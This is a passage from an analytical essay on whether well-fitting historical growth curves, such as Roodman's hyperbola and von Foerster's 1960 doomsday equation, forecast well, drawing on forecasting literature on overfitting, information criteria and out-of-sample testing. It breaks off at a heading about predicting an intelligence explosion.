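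Even if the loop is real, something else could have ended the acceleration, such as research becoming much harder in the twentieth century. Jones's simulation uses a φ of 0.5 for the long record, compared with Bloom's −2.1 for recent decades. Davidson replies that this difference doesn't matter much, because with either value, growth in these models accelerates if output leads to more people and doesn't otherwise.

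We can check the first half of that claim with Kremer's model. If v is the share of output that goes to land, the scale exponent for population works out as

B = 1 − (1 − φ)·v

Kremer's high-end estimate of v, the land share, was one-third, based on sharecropping contracts. With that share, B is 0.83 if φ is 0.5, but −0.03 if φ is −2.1. In the second case, the growing difficulty of research would have ended the acceleration even if families had stayed large. With the same φ but a land share of 10%, B is 0.69 and the acceleration would have continued. Land became less important as industry grew, so Davidson's explanation is probably right for a modern economy, but by a smaller margin than he suggests.

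The second half of Davidson's claim is weaker. A similar parameter in Roodman's model with several inputs has to be below about −0.67 for growth to stop accelerating once population no longer responds to output. Data from 10,000 BCE onwards give a value of 0.2, which implies that growth should have kept accelerating after 1880, while data from 1000 CE onwards give −1.3, which implies that it should have levelled off. Davidson rejects 0.2 because the past 120 years contradict it, and suggests that it may include the effects of one-off improvements such as better institutions for research. That is reasonable, but he is then relying partly on the levelling-off to choose the parameter value that explains it.

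Garfinkel raises a similar problem in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, where he finds that estimating a key parameter of Kremer's model from more recent data may remove the accelerating growth. He also doubts that innovation mattered as much to farming societies as clearing land, spreading existing crops and acquiring draft animals.

Some of these causes are compatible with the loop. A better strain of wheat can spread from farm to farm much as an idea does, and more farmers means more chances to find one. Draft animals are a form of capital, which can accumulate in any growth model. Clearing land is harder to reconcile with the loop, since a society that grows by ploughing new fields will slow down when it runs out of them. Davidson still thinks the loop played an important part, partly because of Kremer's comparison of isolated regions, but he agrees that it isn't the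 full explanation and that major structural changes happened around the industrial revolution.

The AI forecast could still hold even if Garfinkel is right about the past. The equation Y = A·K leads to accelerating growth because people can reinvest output in machines that do all the work, whatever made medieval populations grow. The historical loop makes this more believable by providing a precedent. But the output of farming societies doesn't show whether machines could replace nearly all labour, and someone who already accepts that they could has little need for the precedent.

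## Whether a better fit makes a better forecast

Forecasters of sales, prices and output have often tested whether the model that best fits past data also forecasts best. They fit several methods to the early part of a series and compare the forecasts with the rest. If a closer fit led to better forecasts, accuracy on the early and later data would be strongly correlated. Makridakis (1995), in *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity*, reports correlations of about 0.2 for forecasts one to three periods ahead, which means that fit accounts for about 4% of the variation in forecast accuracy. The correlation falls towards 0.1 by the fifth period and to zero by the twelfth.

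Those studies compared established methods, which all fit reasonably well. Fit would matter more in a comparison that included absurd models, such as a straight line through twelve thousand years of GWP. The low correlations suggest that fit is a poor way to choose between serious candidates, which is what growth forecasters have to do.

A model that fits past data well can forecast badly for three reasons. It may overfit, which means it matches accidents in the data. It may have the wrong mathematical form, so that it fits the available data but forecasts poorly beyond their range. Or the process that drives growth may change after the forecast is made, which is called a regime change. Statisticians have good remedies for overfitting but not for the other two problems.

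### The winner's curse

Overfitting affects even a forecaster who has the right equation and only needs to estimate its parameters. In *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models* (2010), the econometrician Peter Reinhard Hansen starts with a simple case. (He is not the Hanson who divided history into growth modes.) A forecaster estimates an unknown mean by averaging a sample of observations whose standard deviation is 1. With 100 observations, the average typically misses the true mean by about 0.1.

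No other number gives a smaller sum of squared errors in that sample, so the average fits better than the true mean does. If it misses by 0.1, its sum of squared errors is lower by 100 × 0.1², or 1. On 100 new observations, the same miss makes the sum higher by 1 on average. If it misses by 0.2, it looks better by 4 in the sample and does worse by 4 outside it. Let Z1 be the miss measured in standard errors, and let Z2 be the distance of the new sample's average from the true mean, measured the same way. Compared with using the true mean, the estimate gains

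in the sample: Z1²

on new data: −Z1² + 2·Z1·Z2

Z2 is as likely to be negative as positive, so the last term averages zero. Hansen proves that a similar relation holds for a wide class of models when samples are large. Compared with the best possible parameters, estimated parameters fit the original sample better and new data worse, by the same amount on average.

The problem gets worse when a forecaster picks the best of several models. Hansen calls this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In one of his examples, 20 models each use a different variable to predict an outcome that is unrelated to any of them. Ignoring all the variables would give a sum of squared errors of about 100. The model that looks best has an estimated sum of 97.2 after a standard correction for overfitting, but its sum on new data is 104.9. The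 model that looks worst has an estimated sum of 102.0 and a sum on new data of 100.0. Since none of the variables has a real effect, the model that fits best is the one whose estimated effect is, by chance, furthest from zero.

Hansen found the same pattern in 131 US economic series. He fitted a simple one-year-ahead forecasting model to data from 1960 to 1994, then added whichever of 260 other variables most improved the fit. For unemployment, the extra variable cut the average squared error from 1.02 to 0.55 on the 1960–1994 data, but raised it from 0.26 to 0.56 on later data. Across nine major series, adding a variable improved the fit for all of them but worsened the forecasts for seven.

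### Penalties for extra parameters

Statisticians correct for overfitting by charging a model for each parameter. The two usual scores are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives them as

AIC = 2k − 2·ln(L)

BIC = k·ln(T) − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, T is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood of the data at the best-fitting parameters. The preferred model is the one with the lowest score.

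The 2k in AIC comes from the winner's curse. On average, estimating k parameters raises 2·ln(L) by k in the sample and lowers it by k on new data, a gap of 2k. BIC instead approximates the probability of the data under each model, averaged over the model's possible parameter values. According to Diebold, BIC picks the true model with enough data if that model is among a fixed set of candidates, while AIC is better at finding close approximations when none of the candidates is true.

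These penalties make little difference to the main comparisons between growth curves. Roodman's scale exponent, B, is eleven standard errors above zero, so letting it differ from zero improves 2·ln(L) by roughly 11², or 121. With his 36 observations, the penalty for the extra parameter is 2 points under AIC and 3.6 under BIC. Hanson's sum of four exponentials has at least five more parameters than a hyperbola, so its penalty is larger by at least 10 points under AIC and about 20 under BIC. But cutting the average error from 10% to 1.8% on 54 observations would improve 2·ln(L) by about 185 if the errors were independent and normally distributed. They weren't independent, so the true improvement is smaller, but the number of parameters probably explains only a small part of the gap.

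Long-run growth curves therefore differ from the typical case of overfitting, in which a model with dozens of parameters fits every bump in the data. The more likely problem is that researchers already knew the history when they chose the form of the equation. Neither penalty accounts for the equations they considered and dropped.

No penalty of this kind can allow for a change in the process that generates the data. Hansen's derivation assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the old. The penalty depends only on k and T, so a forecaster in 1870 would have calculated the same value whether or not birth rates were about to fall.

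### Two curves with the same past

An equation of the wrong form can pass every test that past data allow. Suppose one forecaster believes that output grows exponentially at 3% a year, and another believes that it follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped path that levels off at a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 times today's output, the logistic growth rate is

3% × (1 − output/ceiling)

which is now 2.97%, or 99% of the exponential rate. With today's output as 1, the exponential reaches e^(0.03t) after t years, and the logistic curve reaches 100/(1 + 99·e^(−0.03t)). Dividing the first by the second gives

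(e^(0.03t) + 99)/100

This ratio equals 2 when e^(0.03t) is 101, which takes about 154 years.

| Years from now | Exponential output | Logistic output | Logistic growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.97% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.87% |
| 100 | 20 | 17 | 2.5% |
| 150 | 90 | 48 | 1.6% |
| 200 | 403 | 80 | 0.6% |
| 300 | 8,103 | 99 | 0.04% |

The same formula works for the past, where t is negative, and gives a ratio between 0.99 and 1, so the two curves have never differed by more than 1%. Roodman's error margin for world output is 1% in 2000 and much larger for earlier dates. Holding back the last 50 years as a test wouldn't distinguish the curves, because forecasts made from them 50 years ago would still agree to within 1% today. More data of the same quality wouldn't distinguish them until output was much closer to the ceiling.

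*Bitcoin's Power Law* (Baquero and Menezes, 2026) fits an exponential and an S-curve in the logarithm of the price to two American stock indices from 2010 to 2026. The two curves' AIC scores differ by 2 points for the NASDAQ Composite and 62 for the S&P 500, while both curves beat a third by more than 5,000. The fitted S-curves level off only after 2026, so they are almost exponential over the years with data.

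The logistic example is fairly reassuring for a forecast to 2100. Because its ceiling is distant, extending the exponential for 75 years gives a forecast only about 8% too high. But with a ceiling of only ten times today's output, the exponential forecast would be twice the logistic one after about 80 years.

The choice of period can change a forecast as much as the choice of curve, and how well a trend line fits doesn't show where it should start. Makridakis plots the inflation-adjusted price of copper over four periods. It falls over a couple of years of monthly data, is roughly level over 14 years, rises over about 45 years, and falls over the whole period since 1800. He prefers the longest series because a short one may cover only part of a cycle, which is also a reason to take Roodman's twelve thousand years seriously. But he would go back only as far as the same process was at work,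 and he judges that this process began around 1800, with the industrial revolution.

### The best-fitting curve for Bitcoin

Baquero and Menezes also compared fit with forecast accuracy for the price of Bitcoin. Bitcoin enthusiasts have long pointed out that the price follows a nearly straight line when both it and the time since the currency's launch in January 2009 are plotted on logarithmic scales. Along this line, the price grows roughly as the 5.6th power of the currency's age. In the growth equation g = s·y^B, B is about −0.18, so growth slows as the price rises.

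After ten years of such charts, many people believed they had found a law. But when Baquero and Menezes changed the start date for counting time, the fitted exponent varied almost threefold, much as a log-log chart of economic growth depends on the chosen singularity date. They also built an artificial series from three S-curves, one for each wave of rising prices, and it passed the same four tests that supporters of the law had used on the real price.

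A curve made of three S-curves fitted the real price much better than the power law, by about 2,500 AIC points. To test whether it also forecast better, Baquero and Menezes fitted ten models to the data available at the start of each year from 2014 to 2024 and forecast up to 24 months ahead. The table gives the typical errors of seven of the models as factors, where 2 means the forecast was twice or half the actual price.

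| Model | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| One S-curve | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| No change from the latest price | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Flexible smooth curve (spline) | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Three S-curves | 1.9 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Latest price plus average past growth | 1.3 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 7.8 | 10^252 | 10^6,773 |

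Two years ahead, the best-fitting curve forecast the price less accurately than assuming it would never change. Baquero and Menezes describe the curve as among the worst long-range forecasters, which is a little harsh, since it came fifth out of ten. But among the five fitted curves, only the polynomial did worse. The polynomial has as many parameters as the three S-curves and also fitted far better than the power law.

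AIC failed here partly because it counts each daily price as independent evidence. The power law's errors had a correlation of 0.998 from one day to the next. By a standard approximation, 5,699 such observations give about as much information for estimating an average as six independent ones. An advantage of 2,500 AIC points may therefore mean very little. Annual growth data have a milder version of this problem, which is one reason Müller and colleagues reduced 118 years of output to 17 numbers.

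The result is less decisive than it looks in the table. It covers one asset and 11 starting dates, and the two-year forecasts overlap. At 24 months, the power law's advantage over the three S-curves is barely significant (p = 0.049), and its advantage over assuming no change is not significant (p = 0.079). The power law also benefited from hindsight, because people proposed it after seeing much of the price history used in the test. A forecaster in 2014 would have had to choose it from among many other curves.

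### Simple methods and combined forecasts

In the Makridakis competitions, held since 1982, forecasters apply their methods to large collections of business and economic data series, and the organizers score the forecasts against later values. In the first competition, the best method overall was simple exponential smoothing, applied to seasonally adjusted data. This method averages past values, giving recent ones more weight, and it beat methods that model the structure of each series in much more detail.

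In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) attribute the early faith in complicated methods to the mistaken assumptions that the model with the best fit would forecast best and that past patterns would continue unchanged. Simple methods had fewer ways to overfit and lost less accuracy when patterns changed.

Changes in the pattern also made forecasters overconfident. In a study that Makridakis cites, 17% of outcomes fell outside the 95% prediction range one period ahead, and 26% did so six periods ahead. If the models had been right, both figures would have been 5%.

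But simpler methods don't always forecast better either. When Makridakis and colleagues tested methods from different decades on data from three forecasting competitions, a recent method that combines several forecasts had the lowest error on almost every measure. A plain average of two standard methods was nearly as good on one of the main measures. Combining forecasts works because different models make partly different mistakes. The recent method also learns its weights from thousands of other series, which a forecaster of world output can't do.

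Averaging the growth forecasts themselves wouldn't work, because one of the models predicts infinity. The closest equivalent is to average the probabilities that the models give to each outcome, as the forecaster does by giving Roodman's curve a one-in-ten chance.

### When extrapolation worked

Some simple trends have held up well. Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied 53 technologies and found that the costs of many tend to fall exponentially, each at its own rate. Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, is the best-known case.

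They modelled each cost as a random walk with drift. Every year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shock permanently moves the starting point for later years. In the simplest version, with independent shocks of typical size σ, a trend estimated from m yearly changes gives a forecast for t years ahead whose error has variance

σ²·(t + t²/m)

The term t represents future shocks, which accumulate. The term t²/m comes from the error in the estimated trend, which recurs in every year of the forecast. With 20 years of data and shocks of 10%, a forecast for 10 years ahead is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and one for 40 years ahead by a factor of 3. Farmer and Lafond's own version also allows shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated.

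They then tested the model by hindcasting. For many past dates, they used only the data available at the time to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast, the errors from different technologies fell on roughly the same distribution, which the model's formula described well. The forecasts were often wrong, but the errors were about as large as the model predicted.

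The hindcasts are much better evidence for extrapolation than a close fit, because they cover many forecasts across dozens of technologies. The sample may make extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is, since technologies that people abandon early rarely leave long cost records. Because the trends were exponential, the results support extending steady growth, with a wide range, more than they support extending a hyperbola. The hindcasts can't show whether world output belongs in the same class as solar panels and computer chips, so that requires a separate judgement.

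### The case for using all the data

Results like Hansen's have led many economists to distrust any relation tested only on the data used to estimate it. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that this distrust goes too far. Standard tests on the full sample already allow for overfitting within a given model, because they require a larger improvement in fit when more variables are added. A relation that passes on the full sample but fails on held-back data may still be real, since a test on fewer observations is more likely to miss it.

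Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, quantify the loss of power. They consider a common test that compares a model's forecasts with those of a simpler version of the model, updating the parameters as each new observation arrives. The out-of-sample result is nearly equal to the full-sample test statistic minus the same statistic for the initial period, plus a constant, so the test subtracts the initial period's evidence instead of using it. Setting aside the first three-quarters of the data for estimation, instead of the first quarter, reduces power as much as discarding 42% of the sample, which is a serious loss with 36 observations of world output.

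Diebold, who helped invent the most widely used test for comparing forecasts, makes the same complaint about how economists use it. He and Roberto Mariano designed it to compare forecasts, including ones from surveys or markets with no model behind them. To decide which of two models better describes the past, he recommends full-sample methods such as BIC. He still thinks simulated forecasts are useful for learning when a model did well or badly.

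Held-back data also guard against overfitting less than they seem to. Inoue and Kilian point out that a researcher who can see how each model performs on the later data can keep trying models until one does well. Several researchers can produce the same effect unintentionally if each tries a different model and only the successes are published. Similarly, refitting a growth curve to data up to 1800 doesn't undo any influence the later data had on the choice of equation.

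But *Comment*, Hansen and Timmermann's reply to Diebold, shows that searching through many models is less likely to produce a false success on held-back data than in the sample. They simulated a researcher who searches through models built from useless variables for one that beats a simple benchmark by a set margin. A single model with four variables has a 5% chance of doing so in the sample, but the researcher has to try 4,845 such models to have the same chance on held-back data. Estimation error makes large models perform worse on held-back data, so a complicated model that beats the benchmark there does so despite a disadvantage. But choosing where to split the data can more than quadruple the rate of false positives, and Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results.

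Whether a relation exists and which model will forecast better are separate questions, and separating them resolves part of this dispute. In the example of the unknown mean, suppose the true value is 0.05 and one forecaster assumes it is zero. Over 100 new observations, this false assumption adds 100 × 0.05², or 0.25, to the sum of squared errors. Estimating the mean from 100 earlier observations adds 1 on average. The false model forecasts better, as it would whenever the true mean was less than one standard error from zero. Similarly, a forecaster could accept that research gets harder as technology advances and still forecast better over ten years by leaving that effect out of the model.

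Inoue and Kilian's *On the Selection of Forecasting Models* compares information criteria with simulated forecasts as ways of choosing a model. When the process generating the data is stable, information criteria can find the best approximation as data accumulate, while simulated forecasts sometimes select a model with too many parameters. If the process changes and the models don't account for it, both methods can select the model that forecasts worse.

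### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether data support a theory more when the theory predicted them than when it was built to explain them (called accommodation). William Whewell thought that successful predictions gave a theory extra support. John Stuart Mill replied that the support is the same whether the theory or the data came first.

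Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober proposed a compromise in 2004, in which successful prediction matters as evidence about how a scientist chose her theory. Suppose one scientist builds a theory from half the data and correctly predicts the other half, while another builds a theory from all of it. If we can't see how they worked, only the first has given us evidence that she didn't overfit. But if we know that both balanced fit against simplicity properly, for example by using AIC, we should prefer the second theory because it draws on more data.

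Roodman's equation needs less support from successful predictions than Jones's simulation, because anyone can inspect it and it has only four parameters, compared with 19. But the number of parameters doesn't show which other equations Roodman would have tried if this one had failed.

### When a good fit is informative

How much a good fit should change a forecast depends on what the rival models implied about the same data. The standard rule for comparing two models, which Diebold sets out, is

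odds after seeing the data = odds before × (probability of the data under model 1 / probability of the data under model 2)

If the fraction in brackets is close to 1, the data barely change the odds between the two models, however closely both fit. This happens when the models are exponential growth and a logistic curve with a distant ceiling. A forecaster who gave the ceiling a 30% chance before looking at 150 years of data should still give it about 30% afterwards.

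Accelerating growth fits the data since 10,000 BCE far better than constant growth does, which is the comparison Roodman made. But two views that both accept the past acceleration and differ only on whether growth will speed up again fit the data from before 1950 about equally well. Only the data since then can separate them, and only if the view that expects more acceleration rules out long pauses.

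A good fit is also stronger evidence for a forecast when the forecast is short compared with the record, and when the same method has already worked on many similar cases. A ten-year forecast of US growth meets the first condition, and forecasts of technology costs meet the second. A forecast of explosive growth meets neither very well. The record covers many years, but the forecast extends to levels of output and growth rates far beyond any in the record, and the method can be tested on only one world economy.

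## How well-fitting growth curves have forecast so far

Some hyperbolic growth curves are now old enough to compare with what happened next. In the most famous example, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population with a typical error of 7%. It calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but the actual population that day was about 8.3 billion.

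Forecasts from curves fitted to gross world product (GWP) have had less time to be tested. But Roodman refitted his model to the data available at earlier dates, which allows a similar check.

### The doomsday equation

The three researchers worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded and eventually levels off, as fruit flies do in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they communicate. Animals that can't cooperate compete with one another, but people can form coalitions against the hazards of nature, and a larger coalition may be more effective. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, and collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ to test the idea. For the number of people N in year t, the best fit was

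N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This corresponds to a scale exponent B of about 1.01 in the growth equation g = s·y^B, almost exactly the value that Kremer later derived from the spread of ideas. The date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

They gave two reasons for trusting the date. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. The 4% is correct in years, but on their curve population doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, then infinitely many times in the next 69 years. The curve also fails far enough into the past. They noted with amusement that it puts the first human about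 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

The paper was meant to stir up the debate about population control. Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists that technology would keep producing enough food, and concluded that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. They proposed a "peoplo-stat" to keep births level with deaths, which at the time meant cutting the birth rate by about half. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

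*Science* printed two batches of letters about the article in 1961, according to *Papers on World Population*, a list on Umpleby's website. Critics objected that the equation ignored practical limits on how fast a population can grow, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). On the curve, the next doubling always takes about half of the time left until doomsday, so from the middle of 2025 population would have had to double in less than nine months. The study *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) also mentions complaints about the equation's "suspicious simplicity".

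Von Foerster and colleagues titled their 1962 reply "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers usually use "projection" for a calculation of what would follow from stated assumptions, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. The subtitle of the original paper is a projection, because it says population will approach infinity if it grows as it had for two thousand years. But they also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, which is a forecast.

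### Three decades close to the curve

Population kept up with the curve for more than thirty years. *Science* published James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. IBTimes UK reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections.

The table compares the curve with United Nations estimates, taken from FindEasy for dates up to 2011 and from StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) for July 2026. The last column shows what the population would have been if it had grown at a constant 1.5% a year from 1960, which is the curve's growth rate for that year.

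| Year | Actual population (billions) | 1960 curve | Constant 1.5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| 2011 | 7.0 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 480 | 8.0 |

The doomsday curve's 29 years of successful out-of-sample prediction up to 1987 were a weak test of whether growth was accelerating, because population had not yet doubled since 1960 and the competing curves were still close together. Constant growth of 1.5% predicts a 1987 population that is 10% too low, and the doomsday curve's prediction is 6% too low. Constant growth of 2%, which is closer to the actual rate in the 1960s, gives a figure only 2% too high. For 2026, the two constant rates predict 8 billion and 11 billion, while the doomsday curve is too high by a factor of almost 60.

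Researchers disagree about when population left the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the change to the 1960s, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* to the late 1970s, and IBTimes UK to about 1993. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the date refers to the growth rate or the size of the population. Roodman notes that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968. From 1960 to 1974 population grew by an average of 2.1% a year, faster than the curve's 1.7%. From 1974 to 1987 it grew by 1.7%, while the curve's rate rose to 2.2%. Population was about 12% above the curve by 1974, so it did not fall below it until about 1993.

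Comparing totals therefore gave reassuring results for almost twenty years after growth began to fall short. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the shortfall earlier, although nobody in the 1970s could have known whether the slowdown would last. The blogger Scott Alexander later argued in the essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* that economic growth left its hyperbolic path around this time because greater output no longer led to more people.

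### A new date of 2030

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is population, against the calendar year, so he didn't have to choose a singularity date first. If B is 1, this plot is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. The points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a straight line, which reaches zero in 2030 when extended.

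Before 1700 the pattern is different. Yakovenko fits the earlier record with a growth rate that has a constant part and a part proportional to population:

g = 1/T + N/C

Here T and C are fixed numbers. This equation gives an infinite population in 3130 when fitted to data up to 1700, and in 2030 when fitted to data from the following three centuries. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. Von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a single hyperbola to the whole period since the time of Christ, and used older population estimates.

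Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population between 1700 and 2000. This fits his explanation, but many other things also grew rapidly in that period.

The date of 2030 is also less certain than the straight line suggests. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had earlier tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data ending in 2000, and all three allowed a reasonable fit, with values of B between about 0.9 and 1.1. Yakovenko narrows the choice to 2030 by using the years since 2000, when population fell below the hyperbola. But he does this by assuming a particular formula for the departure:

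N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Long before 2030, the 32² makes little difference, so the formula nearly matches the hyperbola. Close to 2030, the 32² keeps the denominator above zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion instead of becoming infinite. It then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

Yakovenko argues that the departure came because growth had become too fast for human lifetimes. On a hyperbola with B equal to 1, the quantity 1/g is the number of years left until the singularity, and he thinks it can't shrink much further once it is comparable to a human life. This is a plausible reason for the acceleration to end, but it doesn't explain why population should then shrink. The predicted decline comes from the formula, which is symmetrical around 2030.

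The formula matches the data from 1700 to 2023 closely, but its forecast already looks doubtful. The United Nations puts world population in July 2026 at 8.30 billion, slightly above the predicted maximum. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which tend to be a little lower, so that gap alone may not mean much. The growth rate is a bigger problem, because StatisticsTimes gives 0.83% for 2026, while the formula implies about 0.34%.

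The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to keep growing until the mid-2080s and peak at about 10.3 billion. Its forecasts also change, and its figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than a decade earlier. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, a German news report, the demographer Frank Swiaczny explains why growth continues although the average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2. The large generations born earlier are now having children, and people are living longer. Forecasts based on age groups can account for both effects, unlike a curve fitted to total population.

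Yakovenko says that a delay of a decade or two in the peak would not change his main findings. That is fair for the claim that hyperbolic growth has ended, which the data since 2000 support well. But a delay that long would be a large error for a formula that predicts the year of the peak.

### Testing Roodman's model on later data

Roodman tested his model of GWP by comparing observations with predictions based only on earlier data. For 1820, he fitted the model to data up to 1700. He then simulated 10,000 possible paths from 1700 to 1820, varying the parameters to reflect their uncertainty, and found where actual output fell among the results. He repeated this for later dates, each time adding the data that had become available. Before about 1500, there were often too few observations for the method to produce an estimate.

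Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's forecast, so a forecaster using the model in 1700 would have put the chance of output that high at about one in twenty. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the model's forecasts. If the model were right, three such results in a row would have only about a 1% chance of appearing anywhere among the 14 dates tested.

Since 1960 the errors have gone the other way, even though Roodman refitted the model before each observation. Refitting helps so little partly because the equation uses the same s and B for all twelve thousand years. A few decades of slower growth can lower the estimates only slightly, because the earlier observations still support strong acceleration.

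Adding the data from 2000 to 2019 moved the median predicted date of the singularity, when output would become infinite, from 2031 to 2047. The singularity was therefore forecast to be 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

We can estimate what the earlier fit implied for 2019 by ignoring shocks. Its B was 0.595, and the growth rate on a hyperbola is 1 divided by B times the years left. That gives 5.4% in 2000, when 31 years were left, and 14% in 2019, when 12 were left. Over the same period, output should have multiplied by

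(31/12)^(1/0.595) ≈ 4.9

In Roodman's series, output only doubled between 2000 and 2019. The fit to DeLong's series did much worse. Its median date for output becoming infinite was 2022, which has passed, and the same calculation gives almost a fiftyfold rise in output between 2000 and 2019. The smooth hyperbola that Hanson fitted in the 1990s reached infinity in 2004.

A 16-year shift is not enough by itself to reject Roodman's model, because the 95% range around the 2047 date extends 16 years either way. The recent errors are stronger evidence against the model because they have all been in the same direction.

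### Why the predicted dates keep moving

Roodman's equation gave a median prediction of 7% growth for 2020, twice the recent average of about 3.5%. The main cause is that the equation calculates growth from the size of the economy and doesn't directly account for recent growth rates.

The table shows how long growth takes to reach 30% from three starting rates, calculated using the time formula with B at 0.55. For comparison, it also shows dates from Davidson's simulations, which include random shocks.

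| Growth in 2020 | Years until 30% growth | Date by the formula | Davidson's median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 46 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 85 | 2105 | about 2110 |

Halving the starting growth rate more than doubles the time it takes to reach 30% growth, because a hyperbola rises most slowly at the start. Growth takes 39 years to rise from 2% to 3.5%, another 26 to reach 7%, 13 more to reach 14%, and 7 more to reach 30%. A forecast that starts at 7% therefore leaves out the first 65 of those 85 years.

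Davidson got the date of 2110 by multiplying the model's growth rate by 2/7 at every step, which lowers the starting rate from 7% to 2% and leaves B unchanged. A different adjustment gave dates between 2120 and 2140, depending on an arbitrary choice about timing. The 3.5% version is the fairer comparison for GWP, since 2% is roughly the growth of output per person in the richest countries. That version still delays explosive growth by about three decades without changing how strongly growth responds to size.

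Considering the growth record alone, Davidson gives the adjusted versions more weight than the original, though he doesn't claim that they are better models. If growth in recent decades was unusually slow by chance, starting from the recent rate would make the forecast too pessimistic. The choice depends on whether the shortfall in growth is temporary. In Roodman's equation, a run of bad luck leaves the economy smaller than it would have been, but expected growth immediately returns to the rate for an economy of that size. A forecast of 7% for 2020 therefore assumes that whatever held growth down for decades would stop at once, which nothing in the record up to 2019 suggested.

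Without shocks, the fit to data ending in 2019 also implies growth of almost 9% in 2026 and output about 68% higher than in 2019. Seven years of growth at 3.5% would raise output by only 27%. Unless growth speeds up sharply, each new observation will probably delay the predicted date again.

The doomsday equation can be adjusted in the same way. With B at 1, the peak growth rate of 2.1% in 1968 puts the date of infinite population at about 2016, and the 2026 rate of 0.83% puts it at around 2146. Since the growth rate is expected to keep falling, that date will move further away every year, so the calculation is no longer useful as a forecast.

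### What one missed date counts against

Slightly wrong parameters in an otherwise correct equation can't explain why the 1960 curve's forecast failed. If we make its doomsday 11 years later, twice the stated margin, and leave the other numbers alone, the curve still gives 16 billion people in 2026.

No other positive value of B would help either. Population more than doubled between 1968 and 2026, while its growth rate fell from 2.1% to 0.83%. Calculating B from those two dates alone gives about −1. The equation itself has failed for population, because a larger population has gone with slower growth for more than half a century.

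The equation for GWP has not failed as clearly as the one for population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* finds that world output followed a hyperbola up to 1973, with output inversely proportional to the square of the time remaining until the curve reaches infinity. That corresponds to a B of 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55. Since then, GWP growth has been roughly level, while population growth has fallen steadily. This counts against a curve that predicts explosive growth in the 2040s, but growth could still rise again later.

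The missed dates also amount to something closer to one failure than to four or five. The curves for population and GWP rest largely on the same history of population growth, and the fall in birth rates is a large part of why they all predicted too much growth. The apparent successes overlap in the same way, so the close fits of several hyperbolas to history are not independent pieces of evidence.

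The broader claim that growth has tended to speed up over thousands of years doesn't depend on any of these dates. Roodman's curve predicted too little growth in the nineteenth century, and a forecast of constant growth would have been further off. But a forecast that growth will accelerate again at some point lacks the precise date that made the hyperbola so striking, and is much harder to test.

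Von Foerster and colleagues recognized that a fall in births could make their curve fail. They wrote that stopping population growth would require cutting the birth rate by about half, and IBTimes UK reports that the rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Their projection showed what would happen if past growth continued, so the fall in births doesn't refute it. To turn it into a forecast, they would have needed to predict how many children people would choose to have, and two thousand years of population totals contained almost no information about that.

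## Whether a fit to past growth can predict an intelligence explosion

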